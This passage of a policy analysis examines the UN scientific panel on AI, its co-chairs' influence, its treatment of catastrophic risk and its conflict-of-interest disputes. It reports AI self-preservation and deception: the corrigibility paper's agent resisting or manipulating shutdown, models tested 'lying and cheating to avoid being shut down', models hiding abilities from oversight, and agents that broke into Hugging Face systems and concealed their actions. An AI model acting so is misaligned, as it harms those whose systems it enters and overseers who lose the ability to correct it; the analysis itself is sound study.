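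This rule helps a catastrophic-risk researcher because a sceptic can't delete a warning that most members support. The disadvantage is that Bengio can't add a warning that most of them reject. He has the final say on the Safety Report under the UK government's rules. Ressa told the Assembly that when 40 scientists must agree, "you build toward the center", and described the result as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling".

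There is no public record of how far the two co-chairs steered these choices. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) credits them with facilitating the three-day meeting and more than 60 virtual ones. Whoever runs a meeting can influence which proposals come up and when discussion ends, but tracing that influence would require minutes, and the panel has not released any.

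On the day of the vote in February, Britain urged the panel's members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle differences, and to publish what they agreed. In June it asked whether the panel would publish its methodology, but neither co-chair answered that part of its question. In July, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that they could not tell how the panel had selected and ranked its topics, or even whether it set its own agenda. Virginia Dignum had sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel. Bengio's briefing answers part of the complaint by identifying who chose the working groups, but it does not explain how the members decided what mattered most within them.

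### What limits the co-chairs

Time was probably the tightest limit in the first year. The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July, less than four months after its first meeting, and Ressa said members had roughly a month to argue over the substance. That schedule gave the co-chairs little chance to design the institution carefully, and methods that members adopted in a hurry may not last. Bengio told the Assembly that the panel wanted to refine its processes before the first full annual report in 2027, possibly by adding a way to consult outside experts.

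Governments can also change or end the panel's terms. Under the resolution, the General Assembly may decide whether they should continue when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, the UN agreement behind the panel, at the session that opens in 2027. The members' own terms run until February 2029. The review will come soon after the panel's first full report, so the panel has to impress the governments that will judge it.

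Those governments have said what they want from the panel. In June, India asked it to keep strictly to its mandate and to give the benefits of AI for developing countries as much attention as the risks. The Group of 77 and China asked what "concrete recommendation" the panel was considering to close the gap between rich and poor countries, and Bengio replied that it would make none. Russia wanted the panel to leave out military uses. The European Union suggested nine subjects for thematic briefs, including cybersecurity and malicious use by non-state groups as well as education, jobs and children. A panel that wrote mainly about catastrophe would disappoint much of the bloc that supported its creation, so the rule of anticipated reactions may apply to the co-chairs too.

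The panel can publish short thematic briefs whenever it sees fit, and Oweke notes that they get less scientific scrutiny than the annual report, so they are the easiest way for a co-chair to raise a neglected subject. Ressa said members had discussed briefs on the environment, child safety and whether existing governance measures work, and broader ones on space, quantum technology, courts and financial markets. Her list did not include loss of control or biological weapons.

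The President of the General Assembly appoints two separate co-chairs for each Global Dialogue, the meeting that receives the panel's report, and they choose its main topics. The representatives of Estonia and El Salvador were the co-chairs for the first Dialogue. The co-chairs of the second will consult governments to find "common understandings" on priorities for international AI governance. The resolution requires them to take into account summaries of earlier Dialogues and contributions from others with a stake in AI, but it does not specifically mention the panel's reports. If anyone here has agenda power in Kingdon's sense, it is these diplomats more than Bengio and Ressa.

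The co-chairs have a platform that ordinary members lack. In June, delegates from about 30 countries and groups put questions to them for more than two hours, and the co-chairs could choose which to answer. When Russia's delegate asked about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, co-chair Bengio told the Assembly that leading companies planned to do this and that scientists did not yet know how to make sure AI systems would follow instructions. He added that the preliminary report covered self-improvement "very briefly" and that the subject "deserves more". His answer is slight evidence that he wanted more on a catastrophic risk than the panel's text contained, and it shows that he could raise the subject with governments anyway.

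### People who served on more than one body

None of the 39 members of the UN advisory body joined the scientific panel. The Safety Report has stronger links to each UN body than the two have to each other. The table lists people with a formal role in at least two of the three, excluding informal reviewers such as James Manyika.

| Person | UN advisory body | Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
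|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | | Chair | Co-chair |
| Hoda Heidari | | Writer, January 2025 edition | Member |
| Teresa Ludermir | | Senior adviser | Member |
| Bernhard Schölkopf | | Senior adviser | Member |
| Balaraman Ravindran | | India's nominee on the Expert Advisory Panel | Member |
| Amandeep Singh Gill | Member | UN's nominee on the Expert Advisory Panel | Coordinator of the secretariat |
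| Yi Zeng | Member | China's nominee on the Expert Advisory Panel | |
| Hiroaki Kitano | Member | Japan's nominee on the Expert Advisory Panel | |
| Marietje Schaake | Co-rapporteur | Senior adviser | |
| Alondra Nelson | Member | Senior adviser | |
| Andreas Krause | Member | Senior adviser, January 2025 edition | |

Gill, a UN official, is the only person with a role in all three. According to Oweke, governments had not wanted Gill's office to run the panel's secretariat and hoped to draw on expertise from across the UN. The office still coordinates the secretariat, with help from ITU, UNESCO and other agencies. The UN says the secretariat does not direct the panel's scientific work, and the three staff who helped with drafting answered to the panel on content. But Gill's office helped choose the members of both UN bodies and organised their work, so it has been involved more continuously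 than any catastrophic-risk researcher.

Bengio is the only clear catastrophic-risk researcher on the list, though Zeng may be a second. Jaan Tallinn is not on it. The overlap therefore seems to reflect the tendency of governments and the UN to invite people who have already served on similar bodies. It doesn't show one group of alarmed experts moving from body to body.

Four panel members had worked on the Safety Report under Bengio, its chair, and knew its methods and evidence. The Mila institute says several of its people also contributed to the preliminary report. When Britain asked how the panel would avoid duplicating the Safety Report, Ressa replied that members had "relied upon" its synthesis of AI's impacts and risks. Bengio's decisions about what the Safety Report covers can therefore affect the UN panel's work indirectly, because they help determine which evidence is readily available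 to the panel.

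## What the UN panel's first report says about catastrophic risk

The UN scientific panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, five days before governments met in Geneva to discuss it. Catastrophic risk takes up little of the main text and more of the executive summary. It was most prominent in what the two co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, said when they presented the report to the public.

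### Three months of drafting

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI finished its report, which has 58 pages and 386 references, about three months after its first meeting. It met once in person and more than 60 times online. Ressa said at the launch that they had written the report itself in "about a month and a half", according to the UN transcript. Three staff from the United Nations University helped to draft and edit it, and nine officials from UN bodies acted as rapporteurs. The members put off wider consultation with outside experts until after publication, whereas companies, civil society groups and government nominees comment on the Safety Report before it comes out.

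The main text begins with eight cross-cutting findings, including one on the concentration of AI development in a few companies. Seven chapters follow, one for each working group, each with a "main takeaway" and a list of key points. According to a disclaimer at the front, the content is a "broad consensus" and no member has to endorse every point.

At the launch, Ressa repeated her point to the General Assembly in June that agreement among 40 people pulls towards the centre, so the text expresses the minimum of their concern. She added that the most contested findings had needed the most evidence and negotiation, and that what remained was what all the members agreed on.

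The disclaimer suggests that the text reflects the middle of the group rather than only what its least worried members accepted, so it may go further than the sceptics would like. All 40 members signed off, so none objected strongly enough to put a disagreement on record, though they may not have agreed with every sentence.

At least one strong claim also remained after the negotiation. In the main takeaway of the chapter on AI science, the members wrote that the field is advancing towards "ultimately, self-improving systems". At the launch, Bengio more cautiously called self-improvement "just one plausible scenario". He said he was agnostic about predictions from people in AI companies that it might be 18 months to two years away, and mentioned researchers who think progress has reached a plateau, though he saw no evidence for that. It is odd that a supposedly moderate text is more confident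 on this point than the panel's best-known catastrophic-risk researcher, and haste is a likely explanation.

### What the members wrote about severe risks

The panel discusses loss of control most fully in its finding on AI agents. The members wrote that the risk of losing control "grows significantly" as people give these systems more freedom to act. They considered existing oversight inadequate for managing this risk because nobody can reliably detect a model that is hiding its abilities or intentions. They cited no source for this passage. They added that AI companies' use of AI to write code could speed up progress and make loss of control more likely, since systems that might eventually outsmart people are harder to control.

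The panel discusses biological weapons mainly in a list of seven gaps in the evidence. Its members wrote that studies show AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop and use bioengineered agents, but that the extent of the risk, and the conditions under which it could lead to a deliberate pandemic, "remain poorly understood". They left out military chemical and biological risks, which their mandate excludes.

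The report covers cyberattacks in the most detail. A long box describes how, in April 2026, AI developers and large technology and financial companies began using new models, including Anthropic's Mythos, to look for flaws in common software. One model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The flaw let an attacker crash a machine remotely with two malformed packets. The makers of the Firefox browser fixed 423 security bugs that April, up from 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Attackers could use the same ability to find flaws and exploit them. This is the best-documented severe risk in the report, and probably the easiest for governments to take up, because they already have agencies that deal with cyberattacks.

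The word "catastrophic" appears only twice in the report. In the executive summary, the panel warned that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". At the end of the finding on agents, it called for rules on liability, oversight and incident reporting to ensure society does not build systems "with a potential for catastrophic harm". That comes close to a policy recommendation, which the panel's mandate forbids. The panel did not use the words "extinction" or "existential".

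### Does the report put catastrophic risk first?

A week after publication, Tucker and colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden wrote that it was unclear why the report "foregrounds frontier AI and catastrophic risk" while covering in much less depth the inequalities and widespread harms that existing systems cause. They wrote that these emphases mirror the research of some of the panel's most prominent members. They did not doubt those members' integrity, but argued that without an account of how the panel ranked its topics, nobody can tell whether a topic is prominent because it matters or because of who sat on the panel.

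As a rough test, the table counts each point or paragraph that mentions catastrophe, loss of control over AI systems, or the difficulty of keeping them under human control. It excludes boxes, main takeaways and linking passages, as well as mentions of "control" in other senses, such as a country's control over the foreign technology it uses.

| Text | Total | Mention catastrophe or control of AI |
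|---|---|---|
| Key points in the seven chapters | 71 points | 3 (4%) |
| Eight cross-cutting findings | 57 lettered points | 4 (7%) |
| Executive summary | 12 paragraphs | 3 (25%) |
| Ressa's headlines at the launch | 3 headlines | 1 |
| Co-chairs' statements in the press release | 2 statements | 2 |

Two of the three key points are in the chapter on security and one is in the chapter on governance. A looser rule would also include key points on self-improving AI, models that can tell when they are being tested, attacks on critical infrastructure, and human oversight of AI agents. That would bring the total to eight of 71, or 11 per cent. By comparison, at least 11 key points deal mainly with inequality between countries, languages or social groups. One of the executive summary's three paragraphs on risk deals mainly with catastrophe, a much larger share than in the chapters. Part of the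 difference arises because the summary is counted in paragraphs, which hold more than bullet points.

The charge is therefore half right. The report does concentrate on frontier AI, and the panel's members called general-purpose systems its "main topic". But most of what they wrote about those systems concerns languages, jobs, schools, persuasion, children and concentrated power. Someone who read only the summary might think the panel's main worry was catastrophe, though someone who read all seven chapters would not.

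The point about members' research applies to more people than Tucker and colleagues had in mind. Bengio is an author of at least five entries in the reference list, although two of them are the same document. Bernhard Schölkopf, who works on machine learning, and Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's use of technology, each appear at least three times. A full-page box on why language models produce fluent falsehoods adapts an article that Schölkopf co-wrote. Ressa is probably the co-chair whose concerns most clearly influenced the text. One of the eight findings is that AI "can erode the shared reality", a theme she has campaigned on for years, and the chapter on information and democracy has 12 key points. Loss of control has neither a finding nor a chapter of its own. Other members also study information and democracy, so Ressa may not be responsible for these passages. But if prominence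 in the text measures a co-chair's influence, she had more influence than Bengio.

Tucker and colleagues make a stronger case when they object to a "smoothed" consensus. The panel's mandate is to document disagreements as well as agreement, and the chapter on the economy does this well. It gives forecasts ranging from a productivity gain of under 1 per cent over ten years to a tenfold rise in output with collapsing wages, and explains why economists differ. But the panel mentions no sceptics about loss of control, and doesn't list it among the subjects on which science can't yet draw confident conclusions. AI researchers disagree about loss of control at least as sharply as economists do about growth. The 2026 summary of the Safety Report also omits this disagreement.

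The Umeå researchers also worried that presenting existing rules as unfit for frontier models might push governments towards improvised measures. They gave the example of a US export-control order in June 2026 that forced Anthropic to disable two of its models worldwide for 18 days. The order came before the report, so it only illustrates the kind of measure they feared. The panel's members did write that governance instruments rarely measure their own effectiveness, but they also recommended using a wide range of them, including binding law. Whether that obscures the value of existing regulation is debatable.

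### What the co-chairs added

The press release from the United Nations (2026) has four signed statements. In his, Bengio warns that science cannot guarantee that AI "will not cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users". Ressa calls the risks "to societies, to security, and to our species" too high. The other two statements, from Secretary-General António Guterres and his technology envoy Amandeep Singh Gill, mention neither catastrophe nor loss of control.

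In a separate joint message, the co-chairs wrote that the race for competitive advantage was "leading the world into risks" whose scale people misjudge, according to *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance*, an article by the Nigerian press-freedom group Media Rights Agenda. They also wrote that humans "do not control these systems". The full panel had made the narrower claim that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking.

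None of this contradicts the report. Bengio's statement is a fair extension of a sentence in the executive summary, and Ressa had told reporters that the text understated the members' concern. But both spoke under titles the panel had given them, and far more people read a press release than a chapter on governance. As co-chairs, they could choose which of the panel's many findings to present to journalists. For a catastrophic-risk researcher, that may be more useful than adding a few points to the report.

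Reporters at the launch asked five or six times what governments should do. One asked why the panel had not proposed an international body to examine new models before release. Bengio replied that making recommendations would politicise the panel's work and "pollute" its ability to provide evidence. As co-chair, he could speak at length about societies being unprepared for rapid progress, but he could not name a remedy.

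### How "evidence dilemma" reached the UN

The phrase "evidence dilemma" comes from the first full edition of the Safety Report, but the UN advisory body had made much the same point four months earlier without using the phrase.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI uses the phrase in three places. It appears in the executive summary, at the end of the first finding, where the members call the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable", and in the main takeaway on governance, where they cite the 2026 edition of the Safety Report for it. The distinctive wording, shared meaning and citation make this a clear borrowing.

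Both co-chairs repeated the phrase "evidence dilemma" at the launch. Bengio spoke of "what has been called an evidence dilemma", but did not mention that he had chaired the document that called it that. Ressa described it as the report's central tension and concluded that governments would need courage. The UN's press office used "evidence challenge" instead. Guterres did not use the phrase when he opened the Geneva meeting, and the meeting's chairs did not include it in the points of agreement they listed afterwards.

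The phrase "evidence dilemma" is also less tied to catastrophic risk than its origin in the Safety Report suggests. At the launch, Bengio applied it to employment, where studies take a year or two to appear while the technology keeps changing. A minister could fully accept the evidence dilemma while worrying only about children's use of chatbots and never considering loss of control. The Safety Report gave the UN panel a way to describe decisions under uncertainty that is useful for every risk on the panel's list.

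The panel uses the Safety Report similarly elsewhere. It cites the 2026 edition seven times, under two duplicate entries, and an earlier update once. Most of the citations support ordinary points, such as AI's success at the International Mathematical Olympiad, companies' control over test data, and the misuse of open models. One supports a definition of alignment problems as cases where an AI system's behaviour diverges from human goals and values.

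### A 2015 paper on shutting machines down

The second borrowing comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit closer to the centre of the catastrophic-risk community. Few organisations have warned for longer, or more bluntly, that AI could kill everyone. In the governance chapter, the members wrote that reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous systems "remain underdeveloped". Their only source for this is *Corrigibility*, a 2015 paper published by MIRI and written by Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Stuart Armstrong and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI.

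An AI system is corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or switch it off. Soares and his co-authors studied how to build this into an agent that always picks the action with the highest expected score on a fixed measure of success, its utility function. Such an agent has a reason to stop anyone from pressing its off switch, because it can't score more points once it is off. Its designers could award it points for shutting down, but if they award too many, the agent has a reason to get the switch pressed, perhaps by frightening its operators. If they balance the two so that the agent is indifferent, it has no reason to keep the switch working or to build the same behaviour into new systems it creates. The researchers examined several proposals, but none met all their requirements, and they left the problem open.

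This is a weak source for the claim, because a 2015 paper cannot show that methods remain underdeveloped 11 years later, and the idealised agents it analyses differ a good deal from today's language models. The claim itself is very probably true, and the members had newer evidence available, including the Safety Report. The wording is also stronger in the executive summary, where methods "are lacking", than in the chapter, where they "remain underdeveloped".

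### What the two borrowings prove

Both citations are to work by catastrophic-risk researchers, in a text that 40 experts from 37 countries signed. Probably few other UN documents have cited MIRI on the control of machines, and no panel member objected on the record. This is a gain in standing for a community that officials long regarded as eccentric.

The UN panel's report cites the International AI Safety Report and MIRI's corrigibility paper, but this doesn't show that Bengio's seat on the panel was the reason. He may have suggested either source. But four other panel members had also worked on the Safety Report, and anyone who wanted a recent review of AI risks would have found it without their help. The corrigibility paper is well known among people who study AI safety, and at least one other panel member works in that field. The panel has published no drafts that would identify who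 added each source. It might well have cited the Safety Report under a different co-chair, though it seems less certain that it would have cited the corrigibility paper.

The UN panel's agreement with the Safety Report is weaker confirmation than agreement between two independent bodies would be, because Bengio led both, several people worked on both, and the panel relied on the Safety Report for part of its evidence. The agreement still adds some support, since the economists, doctors and lawyers on the UN panel looked at the claims afresh. But a government official who treats the two documents as separate findings would be counting some of the same judgements twice.

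### Salvaggio's objection to the definition of AI

Eryk Salvaggio, who researches AI and the humanities at Cambridge, sees a less obvious sign of Bengio's influence in the panel's definition of AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act". In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (2026), he objects to this definition and compares it with three earlier official ones.

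| Definition | Where the system's objectives come from | Mention of design |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | "Human-defined" | Systems "designed to operate" with varying autonomy |
| OECD, 2023 | "Explicit or implicit" | None |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | "Explicit or implicit" | Systems "designed to operate" with varying autonomy |
| UN scientific panel, 2026 | No mention of objectives | None |

Salvaggio thinks people have gradually disappeared from the definition, leaving a "system from nowhere" that seems to act by itself. He finds the same habit in the rest of the text. The members wrote that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", or a tendency to flatter users. But companies trained them on human ratings that rewarded flattery, and executives then released them. He makes a similar point about models "lying and cheating to avoid being shut down", since researchers set up the tests and wrote the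 prompts. He connects this language to Bengio's work on existential risk, which he thinks directs attention to what machines might do and away from the companies that build them. He argues that such warnings also serve as free advertising for the industry.

The panel's members do name the companies' role many times. They wrote that "design and deployment decisions" are the main drivers of harm from AI persuasion, a line Salvaggio himself praises, and that AI persuasion is "engineered, not inevitable". They also noted that private firms make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release. OECD officials dropped "human-defined" in 2023, before the panel existed, so Bengio can't be the main cause of the shift in wording.

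A better reply is that a definition should leave open whether training can produce systems with aims that nobody chose. People who worry about loss of control think it can. They may be wrong, but a definition that makes all objectives human-defined would settle the question by wording alone. Responsibility does not depend on the answer. A carmaker is liable for brakes that fail in a way its engineers never intended, and an AI company can be answerable for behaviour, including deception, that it did not design and could not predict.

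This reply doesn't justify the sentence about sycophancy, where the members attributed a business's motive to a chatbot. They could easily have named the developers there. Salvaggio is also right that the panel wrote very little about the workers who label data and moderate content, although it lists data annotation among the parts of the supply chain that need more study.

### How quickly the numbers aged

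Ressa warned at the launch that the figures ran only to May and already felt old. The panel reported a top score of 45 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 questions that experts wrote to be too hard for AI. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports 74.2 per cent, but for a model that could use tools, so the two scores are only loosely comparable. On FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, the panel reported 88 per cent. Models had reached 94 per cent by September, according to *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, October 2026).

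The panel's figures for AI agents went out of date even faster. It cited a study in which the length of the software tasks AI could complete doubled every four to seven months. METR (November 2026), an organisation that tests AI models, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. The panel also cited a test in which agents beat human researchers on tasks of up to two hours but did less well on eight-hour tasks. METR found that public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours about half the time. The panel's members had anticipated this and described the older results as "a floor, not a ceiling".

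Some numbers were weakly supported from the start. Tucker and colleagues pointed out that the panel criticises companies for testing their own products but relies on evidence from those companies and organisations close to them. The clearest example is the statement that AI developers reportedly use AI to generate 75 per cent of their new code. Its source is a blog post by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, which is weak evidence about developers in general. The criticism applies less to the doubling times, which come from METR, an organisation independent of the companies.

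The claim about control aged least. It depends on the absence of a reliable method for controlling highly autonomous systems, and nobody had found one by December. The gap the members described between capabilities and safeguards therefore looks wider than it did in July. An annual report will always go out of date between editions, so the panel's power to publish short briefs in the interim matters.

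### What governments did with it in Geneva

Delegations from 163 countries attended the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance on 6 and 7 July, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gave the panel an hour on the first morning to present its report. Thematic sessions followed on AI's opportunities, divides between countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights. The safety session was about making national approaches compatible. It ran at the same time as the human rights session, so a small delegation may have had to choose between them.

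In his opening speech, transcribed in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, Guterres drew three warnings from the panel's work, about speed, power and truth. Five days earlier, Ressa had highlighted pace, power and control. Guterres touched on control when he said that institutions built to govern machines that follow commands "are not ready for machines that decide". He also asked for common safety baselines for frontier systems. But most of what he said about safety concerned children, for whom he proposed a pledge by AI companies, and his strongest language was about autonomous weapons, which the panel is not allowed to study.

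The two diplomats who chaired the Dialogue later published a summary. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a page from Gill's office, lists the four areas in which they saw agreement emerging:

- AI's promise for development, provided that countries weigh its risks and build capacity
- the need to close divides in computing power, data and skills
- human rights, especially the protection of children
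- international cooperation, with the UN as a meeting place

None of them mentions catastrophic harm or loss of control. CADE, a project that supports civil society groups in digital policy, picks out much the same themes in *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Some of those groups had asked for the summary to include red lines, among them a ban on AI that increases chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue on AI*. The four areas include no such ban.

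One of the panel's ideas does seem to have influenced the chairs. The members had written that the AI divide "is not just about access, but about capacity", and the chairs' first area of agreement calls for countries to build "capacity, not access alone". But developing countries had pressed for help with capacity since before the panel had any members, so the panel may have picked up the theme from governments. The members had also called a UN-based platform "one promising option" for continuing talks between governments, scientists and AI developers, and the chairs agreed that the UN was well placed for such work. Boswell would class this as a legitimising use of expertise.

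A list of what 163 delegations can agree on will always favour the least divisive subjects, so it does not show that governments rejected the warnings about control. Some officials may have reported those warnings to their governments. But the panel exists to inform the Dialogue, and the meeting has had no visible result on the panel's most alarming findings.

The Dialogue could in turn influence what the panel writes. The panel's members promised to take account of the Dialogue's outcomes and said they were ready for "new tasks as set by Member States". If governments set new tasks, they will probably start with the four areas of agreement, which give the panel little reason to write more about loss of control. The panel could still publish a brief on that subject at any time, but by November it did not seem to have published any briefs. Its next annual report will go to the second Dialogue,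 in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027.

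## The dispute over panel members' independence

Yoshua Bengio is not allowed to recommend policy as chair of the Safety Report or co-chair of the UN scientific panel, but he often does so in his own name. In March 2023, before he held either seat, he signed the Future of Life Institute's letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models. He kept signing such appeals after Britain made him chair of the Safety Report. In September 2025 he signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must not cross. Maria Ressa, later his co-chair on the UN panel, announced that call at the UN General Assembly. In October he signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which asked for a ban on developing AI that far surpasses people until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports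 it.

He also runs a research organisation that works on the same problem. Mila's *2024-25 Impact Report* says he announced in March 2025 that he would step down as its scientific director to spend more time on AI safety research and global policy. Three months later he launched LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build a "scientist AI" to act as a guardrail for AI agents, according to BetaKit's *Canada's AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*. He holds this role openly, and the United Nations lists it in his biography on the panel's website.

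Critics worry about both his opinions and his organisation's money, which need different remedies. A person has a conflict of interest if they could gain from a particular finding. A bias is a strongly held view, which a person can have without gaining anything from it. The IPCC's policy treats the two separately, and manages bias by balancing the views within a team of authors. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* warns academies nominating experts that allegations of conflict or bias may damage even a fully competent panel's report.

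### LawZero's donors and the British government

LawZero started with about $30 million in donations. Its backers include Jaan Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation associated with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025). *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero, a nonprofit AI safety lab* (Zeff, 2025) also lists Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, and the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded. A later grant of undisclosed size from the Gates Foundation helped bring the total above $35 million, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research*.

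The British government has also paid organisations that Bengio founded. In April 2025 it announced a £720,000 contract, awarded without competition, for Mila to employ the writers and production staff of the 2026 Safety Report. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's notice, *International Resource* (2025), says that the writers had to be accountable to Bengio as chair and that hiring them through his institute created "a direct link". It also describes Bengio as a "direct Ministerial Appointment", extended for 12 months, and says his job includes promoting the report to policymakers and the media.

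The second payment is a research grant from the Alignment Project, a British programme that funds research on keeping AI systems under control. Bengio joined its advisory board in July 2025. By February 2026 the programme was funding 60 projects, including one led by Bengio at LawZero. His project's grant is worth up to £697,756 over 21 months, according to *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026), an essay on Bengio's overlapping roles. Ministers told the House of Lords that the board has no part in choosing who gets grants, but did not answer a question about what interests its members had declared. Officials confirmed that they had assessed conflicts of interest in the Mila contract, but did not publish the assessment.

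The two awards could total about £1.4 million. They pay for staff and overheads and do not go to Bengio personally. Kahl criticises the institutions and makes no allegation against Bengio. Separate officials check the contract, the grant and the appointment, and nobody has shown that anyone looks at how the three affect each other. This criticism seems right, and the problem would be easy to fix.

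### Can one person separate evidence from preferences?

Bengio gave his fullest defence of the dual role at the UN press briefing on 1 July 2026. An AFP reporter said that the IPCC had once confined itself to describing the science, that this hadn't worked, and that many of its experts had since become campaigners. She asked whether a panel that could not make recommendations was too limited. According to the UN transcript, Bengio replied that truth and preferences are "two different kinds of objects" and that truth gets distorted when they mix. The panel would therefore handle the evidence, and governments would decide what they wanted at the Global Dialogue. He said scientists could still take part in policy debates outside the UN, as he and Ressa both did.

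His example was the political wrangling over IPCC summaries, which is driven mostly by the preferences of governments, whose delegates bargain over the wording. That is a good reason to keep governments away from the text, but it is little evidence about whether a scientist can campaign and assess at the same time.

The briefing shows how hard it is to separate personal views from statements made as a panel member. Ressa made the distinction once, saying "this is me speaking not as a panel chair" before telling journalists that they would have to take the matter to the public if governments did not act. Bengio made no such distinction when he said his role was "to raise a warning" that the world was not ready for self-improving AI. Whether a society is ready depends partly on how much risk its people will accept, which is a preference. Ressa's statement as co-chair that the risks are "too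 high" also depends partly on that preference.

A more awkward moment came at the end, when a reporter asked what would improve the evidence on AI's effects. Bengio remarked that this was a request for a recommendation, then said the panel's report made clear that more investment in research outside the leading companies would help, including at universities and "other independent organizations". His own non-profit, LawZero, is an independent research organisation funded by grants, so the co-chair of a UN panel was describing a policy that could benefit it, although almost any scientist would agree with him.

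Preferences can also enter an assessment before anyone discusses policy. Scientists must decide how much evidence they need before they publish a claim, and that should depend on how bad it would be to get the claim wrong. Philosophers of science call this inductive risk. Of two honest scientists who have read the same studies, one who thinks losing control of AI could kill everyone will want to report weak signs of it, while one who fears needless panic will ask for stronger evidence.

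None of this means Bengio should have to choose between advocacy and his seats. Most leading researchers have opinions about catastrophic risk, and a chair who publishes them is easier to check than one who keeps them private. In practice, the protection comes from colleagues who disagree. The UN panel has a good deal of this protection because most members must accept a claim before the panel's report can include it. The Safety Report has less because Bengio chooses the writers and makes the final decisions.

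### A brief on loss of control

The hardest test so far came on 21 September, when the panel released its first thematic brief as world leaders gathered in New York. The brief covers what an incident that summer shows about loss of control. AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The panel defined loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. The more serious concern was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. In the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that researchers had long warned of three conditions: a misaligned goal,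 the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. He said that all three had now occurred together in a real system.

In some ways the separation held up well. The panel distinguished what the incident shows from what might happen later. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable. A sceptic could accept all of that. The press release is less careful, especially in its claim that the traditional model of safeguarding "is unravelling", which is a lot to conclude from one incident, even with wider research to support it. Qinghua Lu, the panel member who works on AI safety, added that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones", which is very close to a recommendation.

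The brief is also relevant to the question of agenda power. Loss of control was not among the possible subjects for briefs that Ressa listed in June, but the panel chose it for the first one, in the week when it would get the most attention from governments. Bengio may have pushed for this, but a panel under almost any leadership would have wanted to examine such an incident. He clearly has an interest in the result, though, because if governments conclude that AI agents need new safeguards, organisations building those safeguards, such as LawZero, will find it easier to raise money.

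### The Byline Times investigation

Four days later, the British news outlet Byline Times published an investigation of the panel's finances, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026). Ahmed reported that the panel had "close ties" to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

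It is unclear how significant such an acknowledgement is. The panel's founding resolution obliges candidates to disclose all their conflicts of interest, and the UN would expect to find some among 40 experts on AI. According to Kahl, the UN assessed members' declarations before nominating them and agreed on precautions where necessary, including recusal from discussions. By this account, the UN already knew of some conflicts and had tried to manage them. Outsiders cannot judge how well it did so without knowing what members declared and which discussions they were recused from.

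Some ties between AI companies and Bengio's donors were public long before the investigation. Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic and DeepMind, according to his World Economic Forum profile. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, when it was still a non-profit. The overlap is not very surprising, because people who took advanced AI seriously early on often both invested in it and worried about it. Fortune (2020) reported that investing in DeepMind first made Tallinn fear that superhuman AI might destroy humanity.

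It is also hard to say which way these ties would push Bengio. A donation to LawZero gives him no share in Anthropic's profits. An investor in Anthropic would probably lose money from the ban on superintelligence that Bengio supports, but might gain from a UN brief that embarrasses OpenAI, its main rival. The more realistic worry is that LawZero depends on a small group of donors who already believe AI could be catastrophic, so Bengio would risk losing their funding if he changed his mind.

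Technology companies have more direct routes into the UN than the panel. In July, the International Telecommunication Union, one of the three UN bodies that reviewed applications for the panel, was about to convene an AI commission co-chaired by Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff. Common Dreams reported, citing Axios, that the commission's members included the chief executive of Amazon and a co-founder of Anthropic. The commission is separate from the scientific panel, but Salesforce also employs one of the panel's members.

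### What the panel discloses

Tucker and colleagues had already criticized the lack of information in July. In its preliminary report, the panel thanked the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund that originated in technology wealth. The panel did not give the amounts, separate money from help in kind, mention any conditions, or publish declarations of its members' interests. The Umeå researchers wrote that this was "not evidence of capture", but they thought it awkward for a panel that warns about the concentration of AI in rich countries to depend on three rich governments and such a fund.

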